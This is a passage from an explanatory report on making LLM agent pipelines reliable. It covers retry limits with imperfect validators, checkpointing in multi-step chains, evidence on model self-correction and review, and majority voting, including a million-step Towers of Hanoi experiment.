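The orchestrator retries until the validator accepts something or N attempts have failed. To succeed on attempt n, the pipeline needs n − 1 rejections followed by an accepted correct result, which has probability (1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹a. Adding this up over all N attempts gives

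success after N attempts = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor, a/s, is the precision ceiling. The second is the chance that the validator accepts at least one of the N results, and it approaches 1 as N grows. Iyengar proves the same formula for a pipeline that generates all N results first and then submits a random one of those accepted. This is equivalent to putting the results in random order and taking the first accepted one.

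Suppose a step has p = 0.6, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3. Then a = 0.54 and s = 0.66.

| Attempts allowed | Correct answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, unchecked | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0% |
| One, checked | 54.0% | 12.0% | 34.0% |
| Two, checked | 72.4% | 16.1% | 11.6% |
| Three, checked | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% |
| Unlimited, checked | 81.8% | 18.2% | 0% |

A single checked attempt again gives fewer correct answers than an unchecked one, but here a second attempt more than makes up the difference. After three attempts, the pipeline is within about three percentage points of the highest share of correct answers it can reach, and the remaining errors are ones that the validator accepts. More attempts also raise the share of wrong answers, from 12% to 18%, but it stays well below the unchecked worker's 40%.

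The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. Before the check, the odds that a result is correct are p to 1 − p, or 1.5 to 1 in this example. Acceptance multiplies the odds by t/f, which is 3, so they rise to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 81.8%. Unlimited retries are therefore more likely to give a correct result than an unchecked worker whenever t is greater than f, even if the validator is poor.

Because only the ratio of the two acceptance rates matters, reducing false acceptances usually raises the ceiling more than accepting more correct results. Accepting every correct result would raise the ceiling only to 83.3%, while cutting the false acceptance rate from 30% to 10% would raise it to 93.1%. A low true acceptance rate mainly leads to extra attempts, but a false acceptance ends the loop with a wrong answer. A proof checker has a false acceptance rate of practically zero, so its ceiling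 is near 100% for whatever property the theorem states, provided that the worker can find a proof.

### Why uneven difficulty lowers the ceiling

The calculation so far assumes every task is equally hard. If the worker instead solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its average accuracy is still 50%, but with the same validator the ceiling is lower than for a worker that solves every task 50% of the time.

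| Tasks | Success with one checked attempt | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| All at p = 0.5 | 45% | 75% |
| Easy half, p = 0.9 | 81% | 96.4% |
| Hard half, p = 0.1 | 9% | 25% |
| Both halves together | 45% | 60.7% |

On a hard task, almost every result that reaches the validator is wrong, so an accepted result has only a 25% chance of being right. Easy tasks usually pass on the first try, so retries make little difference to them and mostly go to the hard tasks.

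Answers accepted on later attempts are therefore less likely to be correct. In this mixture, 75% of the results accepted on the first attempt are correct, compared with 51% on the second and 34% on the third. This is because repeated rejections suggest that the task is hard. After two rejections, there is a 94% chance that the task belongs to the hard half. If every task had the same p, an answer accepted on the third attempt would be as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first.

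A developer who puts average accuracy and average validator error rates into the formula will therefore usually be too optimistic. The formula has to be applied to each task, or each group of similar tasks, before averaging the results. The validator's error rates may also vary between tasks. Iyengar found that a model judge of software changes was more lenient on easy problems, and that allowing for this roughly halved the error in the forecasts of success.

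### The ceiling in experiments

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued that there is a ceiling on how much retries can help, before Iyengar turned the argument into a full formula. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with unit tests. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per problem. The original tests served as the validator, and a much larger set, HumanEval+, determined which accepted programs were correct.

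Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Even with unlimited retries, some of these models would have scored below a single attempt by GPT-4o. The wrong programs that passed often failed on unusual inputs, such as an empty list or decimal numbers where the original tests used only whole ones. Much of the effect came from coding problems with poor tests, so better tests would have raised the highest score that retries could reach.

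Iyengar reports a result that seems to contradict this. Across 17 models on the same problems, the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong programs that the tests accept) rose with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A plausible reason is that a strong model's mistakes are subtler, so its wrong programs fail fewer tests. The two results are not directly comparable, because Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

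For example, suppose two models each write 1,000 programs, and all correct programs pass the tests. A weak model is right 10% of the time and has a false acceptance rate of 1.5%, so 100 correct programs and about 14 wrong ones pass, and 12% of the accepted programs are wrong. A strong model is right 90% of the time and has a false acceptance rate of 31%, so 900 correct programs and 31 wrong ones pass, and only 3% of the accepted programs are wrong. The strong model is the better choice, even though the tests catch a smaller share of its mistakes. A developer who switches to the strong model but keeps the old estimate of f will overestimate the benefit of retrying.

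Validators that give scores are easier to adjust. Iyengar applied 19 scoring models to maths answers at a fixed pass mark, and 16 of them accepted wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models more often than from the smaller one. Iyengar then reset the pass mark for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With the new pass marks, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about as many as would be expected by chance.

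The loss from checking a single attempt also appears in practice. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. On 492 of them, an agent built on a 32-billion-parameter model solved 32.5% when it submitted its first attempt unchecked. Accepting only the attempts that a model judge considered more likely right than wrong cut this to 25.1%. The best policy that Iyengar's method found used no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two attempts, and a stricter one from four attempts on. A team that would rather leave a bug unfixed than merge a faulty fix might still check a single attempt, since these figures count submitting no fix as a failure.

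On MATH, the gap between finding a correct answer and choosing it was much larger. With thousands of attempts per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer on 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct on only about 43%. Further attempts did not help, because on many problems the model's most common answer is wrong, and a larger sample only confirms which answer is most common.

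Better selection can close part of this gap. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combined many judges and scoring models, gave more weight to those that seemed more accurate, and submitted the answer with the highest combined score. With this method, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 87.7% across their tests, about the level of OpenAI's stronger o3-mini. The gain doesn't carry over to every kind of question. In Iyengar's analysis of the team's data, the combined score picked a right answer on 86% to 93% of problems from a MATH subset, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it did so on only about 43% of problems, less than the 46% to 49% from asking a single judge about each answer.

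Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier. Iyengar's paper is from October 2026, but it reanalyses published answers from those models and doesn't test current ones. The formula is the same for every model, but p, t and f vary by model and have surely changed since then.

### Chains of steps

A pipeline succeeds only if every step is right, so small error rates compound. If a worker gets each step right 95% of the time, a 20-step pipeline succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

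Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out what a check after every step adds. With unlimited retries, the accepted result of a step is wrong with probability q:

q = f(1 − p) / s

A chain of n steps then succeeds with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If the validator accepts 95% of correct results and 20% of wrong ones, then s = 0.9125, q is about 1.1%, and the 20-step chain succeeds 80% of the time. Each step takes 1/s, or about 1.1, attempts on average, so the whole chain needs about 22 worker calls and 22 checks, compared with 20 worker calls for an unchecked chain.

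Retries are much more valuable here than on a single step, where the same validator would raise success only from 95% to 99%. The limit on retries matters more as well:

| Attempts allowed per step | Success of the 20-step chain |
|---|---|
| One, unchecked | 36% |
| One, checked | 13% |
| Two, checked | 69% |
| Three, checked | 79% |
| Unlimited, checked | 80% |

A pipeline that checks every step and stops at the first rejection does far worse than one with no checks, because a single false alarm ends the run. Allowing one retry per step makes the checked pipeline do much better, because a single false alarm no longer ends the run.

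The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that error rates are the same at every step. If the worker's 5% error rate came from a few steps that it always gets wrong, retries would give the validator more chances to accept the same mistake. Requiring two checks to accept each result would raise the success rate to 95% if their errors were independent, but errors from two calls to the same validator seldom are.

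An orchestrator can also run several steps before checking the result, and return to the last accepted point if the check fails. Checking less often saves on checks, but each error then wastes more work. Zhao and colleagues show that, with a perfect check, the cheapest interval is roughly √(c/ε) steps, where c is the cost of a check relative to a worker call and ε is the error rate per step. This approximation holds when checks are cheap and errors are rare. With ε = 0.05 and a check that costs as much as one worker call, the exact optimum is about four steps. A 20-step chain then costs the equivalent of 31 worker calls on average, compared with 42 if the orchestrator checks after every step and 59 if it checks only at the end.

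Zhao and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps with very large numbers. The model made an error on 4.9% of steps in a calibration run, which implies that 45% of unchecked chains should succeed, and 51 out of 100 did. When a program checked the result every four steps and sent the model back after an error, only 1 chain in 100 failed. The program could compute the right answer itself, so the experiment confirms the predictions about how errors accumulate and how much extra work rollback takes, but doesn't test an imperfect check. The error rate also varied sharply along the chain, which contradicts the assumption of equal rates.

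In a separate test with chains of 16 maths problems, GPT-6 Astra solved every problem in all 70 chains when a model judge checked each step. Without a judge, and with the full history in every prompt, it did so in 65 of the 70. The prompts in the checked version were also about eleven times shorter overall, which may explain part of the difference.

### When to stop retrying

How long to keep retrying depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose again that a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. If a share π of the results accepted on the next attempt will be correct, accepting one adds π − c(1 − π) to the expected score. Leaving aside the cost of computation, another attempt is worthwhile only if

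π > c / (1 + c)

When all tasks are equally hard, π never changes, so the orchestrator should either retry until something passes or not attempt the task at all. When some tasks are harder than others, π falls with every rejection, so there is a definite stopping point. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks above, π was 75%, 51% and 34% on the first three attempts. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good (c = 1), π has to exceed 50% for an attempt to be worthwhile, so the orchestrator should stop after two. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm (c = 4), π has to exceed 80%, so even the first attempt is not worthwhile with this validator.

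Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern on HumanEval. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models shown. With larger penalties, the best limit could be zero. The limit varied between models for reasons the researchers could not identify, and for some models the quality of accepted programs fell much more slowly. These were short programming problems with human-written tests, so the limits are unlikely to suit other pipelines.

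When there are many tasks and a limited budget, the orchestrator also has to consider whether to use the next attempt on a different task. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) compare working on each task until it is solved with trying every task once before returning to the failures. In their example, an agent with eight problems and 120 attempts gets stuck on the third problem and never reaches the other five if it has to solve each one before moving on. They prove that trying each unsolved task once per round is the best way to spread independent attempts when nobody knows in advance which tasks are hard, and that this strategy keeps its advantage with an imperfect validator as long as t is greater than f. Their measure counts correct answers but doesn't penalize wrong ones, so a pipeline that acts on its answers still needs a stopping rule for each task.

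If the pipeline only accepts or rejects results, more attempts at a task don't help once the validator has accepted one. On programming contest problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first accepted result gave about the same success rate as using every attempt, with 5% to 25% less computation. Using the saved computation on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

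If the validator gives scores, an alternative to retrying until a result is accepted is to make a fixed number of attempts and submit the highest-scoring one. *ROC-n-reroll*, a mainly theoretical paper, shows that retrying until acceptance does better for the same amount of computation. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that with two or more attempts allowed, submitting the highest-scoring result did better than retrying until a result reached a pass mark, for every pass mark tried. The two findings are compatible because Iyengar compared the methods at the same number of allowed attempts and did not count the computation saved by stopping early.

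No single retry limit suits every pipeline. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for loops that repair a plan after each check. The confidence level at which such a loop should stop ranged from 0.29 to 0.95 across its settings. Iyengar proposes using a pilot to choose the limit. The developer runs the worker, typically 8 to 64 times, on each of a set of tasks with known answers, records what the validator accepts, and estimates how p, t and f vary between tasks. On new tasks, limits chosen this way came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible choice, while every fixed rule tested lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The pilot has to use the same worker and the same kinds of task as the real pipeline. When Iyengar used a small pilot of the oldest software agents to predict the coverage of newer ones, every forecasting method gave forecasts that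 were far too low.

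## Can agents find and repair their own mistakes?

A revision builds on the rejected result, while a retry starts over. If the extraction worker in the revenue pipeline has read three figures correctly and added three zeros to the fourth, a revision only has to fix the fourth. But the agent needs to know which figure is wrong, and it may introduce an error into a correct one. Much of the research is about self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer without outside information such as a test result or a validator's verdict.

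### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Yin Li, 2026; not the Li who studied duplicated actions) divides self-correction into detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the first faulty step, and repairing the answer. Li gave three older models 500 of the more complex problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions, then returned each model's wrong answers to it.

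| Model | Wrong answers out of 500 | Detected | Repaired | Repaired with a hint about the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

Claude 3 Haiku repaired more errors than it detected. This is possible because Li used separate prompts for detection and repair, and a model that works through a problem again can reach the right answer without identifying the mistake.

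The two weaker models repaired a larger share of their errors than DeepSeek-Chat did. Li's explanation is that strong models make fewer arithmetic slips, so their remaining errors are mostly misreadings and faulty plans, which are harder to fix. The evidence for this is thin, because the models classified their own errors and DeepSeek-Chat made only 30. It repaired five of them, so the 95% confidence interval for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35% and overlaps with those of the other two models.

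Li reports that hints about where the error was hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat repaired eight errors with hints and five without. The other two models did much worse with hints. The models wrote the hints themselves, so many may have pointed to the wrong step.

A bigger problem for pipeline designers is that Li tested only wrong answers. A model that called every answer wrong would score 100% on detection, and a model that changed its answers at random could only improve its accuracy. The experiment can't show how many correct answers the same prompts would have made wrong.

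### Early gains and the first objection

Two methods from 2023 made self-correction popular. In Self-Refine, one model writes an answer, then criticises and revises it over several rounds. In Reflexion, an agent writes down lessons from a failed attempt and reads them before the next one. Both papers reported gains. However, *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) points out that Reflexion's lessons draw on outside signals, such as a score for the attempt. Reflexion's gains therefore don't show that a model can find its mistakes unaided.

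*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that, without outside feedback, models struggled to correct their reasoning and sometimes did worse after trying. GPT-4 first answered 191 of 200 GSM8K questions correctly, but after one round of self-correction it had only 183 right. When the researchers used the true answers to decide which responses to revise, GPT-4 got 195 right.

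In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) calculates from these totals that self-correction spoiled between 8 and 17 correct answers, since only nine answers were wrong at the start. The guided version left the correct answers unchanged, so GPT-4 repaired exactly four of the nine wrong ones. The model could fix some of its errors, but without the true answers it spoiled more answers than it repaired.

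### When a revision is worth making

Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, gives a rule for when a second attempt pays off. Suppose a validator flags some answers and the pipeline replaces each of them with a new version. Let P be the share of flagged answers that are wrong, R the share of those that the new version repairs, and D the share of flagged correct answers that it breaks. The pipeline gains only if

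PR > (1 − P)D

which is the same as P > D / (R + D).

If an agent flags 100 answers as mistakes and 60 of them are wrong (P = 0.6), repairing 30% of the wrong answers (R = 0.3) fixes 18. If it also breaks half of the 40 correct answers (D = 0.5), it loses 20. The result is two fewer correct answers, even though most of the flags were justified. At these values of R and D, at least 62.5% of the flagged answers must be wrong for revision to break even.

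If the pipeline revises every answer, P is the worker's error rate, and the rule is very hard to meet when the worker is good. Reitich calculates that R must be more than three times D when the worker is right 75% of the time, and more than 19 times D when it is right 95% of the time. At 95%, a revision step that breaks more than one correct answer in 19 lowers accuracy even if it repairs every error. The same prompt can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one. GPT-4 started at 95.5% in the test by Huang and colleagues, so revision could break very few correct answers before accuracy fell.

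Hegde applied the rule to LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, on 1,319 GSM8K questions. A trained classifier checked each written solution for signs of error, such as false equations or numbers from the question that the solution never used. It flagged 540 answers, of which 473 (87.6%) were wrong. The model then tried the flagged questions again with worked examples chosen for the suspected type of mistake, so this was closer to an informed retry than to a revision.

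The second attempt corrected 58 of the 473 wrong answers but made 50 of the 67 correct ones wrong. At those rates, retrying improves accuracy only if more than 85.9% of the retried answers are wrong, and 87.6% were. The net gain of eight questions raised accuracy from 27.8% to 28.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The best of Hegde's other methods, which chose between the first and second answers, gained 15 questions, which wasn't statistically significant either.

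About two thirds of the wrong solutions contained no false equation, which limits what a check can catch by looking only at the solution. In one question, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day and she eats three. The model multiplied 16 by 3 instead of subtracting, then got all the later arithmetic right. The missing quarter in the revenue pipeline is the same kind of error.

Hegde estimates that a detector that flagged 540 wrong answers and no right ones would have led to only 66 more correct answers, or five percentage points, because the model so rarely repaired an error. Doubling the repair rate would have added about as many. The relative benefits of better detection and better repair are probably different for current models. LLaMA-2-7B-chat got 72% of the questions wrong the first time, so most second attempts were at problems it couldn't do.

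### Self-correction in newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated the experiment on models from 2025 and early 2026, again without outside feedback. Across all the models together, revision improved the results on every benchmark, but the gains varied a lot. Their counts of changed answers make it possible to calculate R and D for each case, since the models revised every answer:

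| Task and model | Accuracy before | Wrong answers repaired (R) | Correct answers broken (D) | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas, Mistral Large | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | 65.0% |
| Logic formulas, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Hard reasoning, open answers, Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | 82.3% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
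| Expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% |
| Expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |

In the logic task, a model must find a combination of true and false values that satisfies a formula. This can be hard, but the model can check its answer without outside help by substituting the values into the formula. Four of the five models improved substantially on this task, and the fifth, Gemini 3 Pro, went from 97% to 100%. Two model judges also rated how easy it is to verify answers to each type of question in the hard reasoning benchmark, and revision tended to help more on the types they rated easier.

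The expert questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 77% of its correct answers on these questions, but its accuracy still rose slightly because 89% of its first answers had been wrong. On multiple-choice questions, a model that guessed again could produce much the same pattern. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model recognised its mistakes.

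Claude Haiku 4.5 also did worse after revising in Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words. It replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, whether or not the clue was good. A developer can measure that rate without knowing any correct answers, and a rate near 100% suggests that the revision prompt is causing unnecessary changes.

These results are clearly better than GPT-4's in 2023, but the tests used different problems, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the models. Each revised answer also took two or three model calls, compared with one for each original answer. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with other uses of the extra calls, such as retrying from scratch or taking a majority vote.

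### Errors in a model's own output

A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it is less likely to correct errors in its own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by presenting the same error either in the user's message or inserted into the model's own reply, which the model then continues. If the model corrects the error only in the user's message, it had the knowledge to correct it in its own reply.

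Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On average, 14 open models without reasoning training were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own reply than when it came from the user. For example, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the error came from the user would do so only about 28% of the time when the error was in its own reply. The 64.5% is a relative drop, not the share of their own mistakes that models overlook.

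The probable cause is the training data, because people who write example answers for models rarely include a mistake and its correction. In the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", which often introduce a correction. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these sets cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any extra training, cut the average blind spot by 89%.

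Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies. Among proprietary models, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) had a blind spot of 41.4%. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about open models in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They altered steps in the models' reasoning and found that many models recovered, including some without training in long reasoning. Both findings can hold, because a model may correct many errors in its own text and still correct more in somebody else's.

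Tsui inserted the errors in all these tests. The effect was much smaller for errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented those errors as coming from the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting a worker's output as someone else's is easy and may help a little, but this evidence suggests that about nine in ten errors would remain.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

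An agent that reviews a document usually has the whole conversation that produced it, including the reasoning behind any mistakes. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a reviewer does better without that conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items (Python functions, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), and five errors were planted in each. The same model then reviewed every item three times under each of four conditions.

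| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session, item only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

F1 combines the two columns before it and is high only when both are high. The fresh session given only the item clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single review in the same session could be due to chance (p = 0.26).

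The first version of the paper claimed that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song later found that in one run of the single same-session review, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that they came from the model. The table leaves that run out. Including it would have made the fresh session's lead over a single same-session review statistically significant.

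Language also confounds the comparison. The items were in Korean, and reviewers in the original session answered in Korean while those in fresh sessions answered in English. English may have helped the model reason, but the scoring program matched the findings against Korean descriptions, which may have lowered the English reviews' scores.

Song's results support using a fresh session for a second review, but they don't show that this works better than reviewing once in the original session. Reviewers in every condition missed more than 70% of the planted errors, so a review that finds no errors is only weak evidence that there are none.

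### Is correct feedback enough?

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan tested whether small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, could correct their errors when shown the right answers. Each model saw its wrong answer alongside the right one, wrote itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, and then tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average, and reasoning models gained no more than the others. The models retried only questions they had got wrong, so retrying could not lower their accuracy, and a second attempt without a hint would probably have solved some of those questions too.

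A validator can give much more direct feedback. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write text that met rules a program could check, such as an exact word count. After each draft, this validator listed every remaining violation, such as the text being 12 words too long. The same validator decided whether the draft passed, so the feedback was always correct and complete. Each model could revise up to eight times.

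| Model | Exact length | Required words | Sentence rules | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

Correct feedback was enough for the two best models, which almost always succeeded on these tasks, but not for most of the others. Model size didn't reliably predict success, since Llama 3.1 8B did far better than a Qwen model four times as large. When Llama and three other models revised identical drafts to an exact length, Llama's success rate was 42 to 77 percentage points higher, so the gap didn't come from better first drafts.

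Some models hardly acted on the feedback. When the program's feedback was to remove up to 10 words or add up to 20, Qwen3 30B-A3B's typical revision left the word count unchanged. A developer who sees a loop fail may blame the validator when the worker caused the failure. Running the worker on a few cases with known errors and exact feedback would show which one caused it.

Most real tasks don't come with a complete list of violations, but a program can still supply useful evidence. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026) had models translate logic puzzles and planning problems into a formal language. A solver ran the translation, and the model read the output and either accepted the solution or revised the program. Average accuracy rose from 51.3% for direct answers to 78.0% for the whole system. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 62.9% to 93.9%, while DeepSeek V3, the only model without reasoning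 training, rose from 34.3% to 45.0%. The gain is not due to revision alone, because the solver also did the searching that the models would otherwise have done in text.

Unchecked outside information can also do harm. Reitich asked a model to revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them when it worked alone and 100 when it also received material written by another model. In a separate test on 500 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% when it saw solutions by a weaker Mistral model. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% when it saw Llama's solutions. These were small open models, and stronger ones may be better at ignoring bad advice.

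### More rounds of revision

Further rounds help some models more than others. In Yin Li's experiment, up to three rounds of checking and solving again raised the share of repaired errors to 68% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 61% for Claude 3 Haiku, but only to 20% for DeepSeek-Chat. This experiment, too, started only from wrong answers, so the figures don't show how often the same process would make correct answers wrong.

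Jiang and colleagues found that between 79% and 90% of failed revision loops, depending on the type of task, contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. Loops that had repeated a draft by the fourth revision were also much less likely to succeed later, even after the researchers allowed for how far the draft was from its target. This doesn't prove that repetition causes failure, but an orchestrator can detect an identical draft with almost no computation and use it as a signal to start again or try another model.

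Jiang and colleagues tried to break the cycle by deleting the conversation history of two small models that were stuck on exact-length tasks, keeping only the task, the current draft and the latest feedback. This made the next draft more likely to be new, by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose by only 11 points for Llama, to 22%, and 5 points for GLM-4, to 8%. On other tasks, deleting the history sometimes made the models repeat themselves more.

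*BioAgents* (Mehandru, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for questions about analysing genetic data that rates its own answers and runs the agents again when a rating is too low. Answers that took more rounds ended up with lower ratings, which the team interprets as a sign that repeated refinement reduced quality. But as with retries, the hard questions take the most rounds, so this correlation doesn't show that refinement caused the lower ratings. The system used Phi-3, a small model from 2024, on three workflows, and its ratings may not track accuracy. To find out whether extra rounds do harm, a developer would have to score every draft against a known answer and compare successive drafts for the same question.

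## Does agreement among agents show that an answer is right?

When an agent overlooks its own mistake, other agents can outvote it. If one of three extraction workers adds three zeros to a revenue figure and the other two read it correctly, a majority vote removes the error, even though nothing checks the figure against the filing. But if the filing states its unit in a heading that the extraction tool drops, all three workers may make the same mistake. The orchestrator then receives three matching figures, just as it would if all three were right.

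### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of n voters (an odd number) is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

sum over all k > n/2 of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

As the group grows, this probability rises towards 100% if p is above one half and falls towards zero if p is below one half.

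| Each voter is right | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 97% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 90% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% |
| 30% | 22% | 10% |

Voting strengthens whatever answer the agents already favour, so it helps on easy questions and hurts on hard ones. It can lower overall accuracy even when the agents are right more than half the time on average. Suppose each agent is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. Putting that average into the formula gives 73% for a vote of nine, but the vote is actually right 55% of the time, less often than a single agent, because its accuracy is almost 100% on the easy half and only 10% on the hard half.

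The threshold of one half applies only when there are two answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that with more options, a large enough group will almost always choose the right answer, provided each agent is more likely to give that answer than any other. The right answer can win with 40% of the votes if the wrong votes are split among several others. But with four options and the right answer leading the next by 20 percentage points, this version of the theorem applies only to groups of more than 100 agents.

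Agents that make random arithmetic slips tend to reach different wrong answers, but agents that share a misunderstanding tend to reach the same one. For example, every agent that overlooks the missing quarter in the revenue pipeline will report growth of 10%. The jury theorem assumes that errors are independent, and He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Minority Sentinel* that language models violate this assumption because they learn from similar text. The next section covers how much correlated errors reduce the value of extra votes.

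### A million steps without an error

The case for voting is strongest in long chains of very simple steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. An agent that gets 99% of moves right would, on average, make its first mistake after about 100 moves.

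MAKER uses a separate agent call for every vote on every move. Each call's prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. The agent returns the next move and the resulting positions, which become the input for the next step. The prompt stays short because it leaves out the earlier history.

For each move, the system collects answers until one of them leads every other by k votes. If there are two candidate answers and each vote is right with probability p, the right answer wins with probability

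pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a lead of one vote gives odds of 99 to 1 that the answer is right, and each further vote in the lead multiplies those odds by 99. A lead of three gives odds of about 970,000 to 1, or roughly one error per million steps. A lead of four gives about one error per hundred million steps. Increasing the lead from three to four raises the chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error from 34% to 99%.

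This rule needs fewer votes than a large vote on every move, because most moves are settled after the first k votes and only disputed ones need more. The lead required for a given chance of success also grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

The method depends on small steps. If each agent made many moves per call, two votes would match only if the whole sequence matched. At p = 0.99 and with the same required lead, the cost formula implies that a run would cost 2.7 times as much with 100 moves per call and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000.

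MAKER also discards answers that exceed 750 tokens (words or parts of words) or have the wrong format, and generates new ones. Many systems would repair a badly formatted answer, but Meyerson and colleagues suspected that such answers came from confused reasoning. To see what the length limit was removing, they let agents write longer answers for the first two votes on each move. About 10% of answers above 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones.

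Long answers were too rare to change the average much, but the errors clustered on particular moves. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two moves at most, but without the discarding rule this happened considerably more often. The rule therefore helped mainly by making errors less correlated, which voting depends on.

The full run used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, with a lead of three. It made every move correctly, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

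The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The strategy in the prompt determines every move, so each step has exactly one right answer and a program can count votes by comparing text. The steps are nearly all equally hard, and besides the strategy, the agent needs only the positions of the disks and the previous move. Meyerson and colleagues also knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure the error rate on a sample before choosing k. In the revenue pipeline, copying a number from a table is a similar step, but deciding which reports to fetch isn't.

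Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can also solve the puzzle. They used the puzzle to test whether language models can reliably carry out a known plan, and they excluded models with tools. The experiment doesn't show how to divide a less orderly task into steps this simple. Voting also can't correct a step on which agents usually give the same wrong answer. A larger k makes that answer more likely to win the vote, and one such error is enough to make a million-step solution fail.

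### What debate adds to a vote

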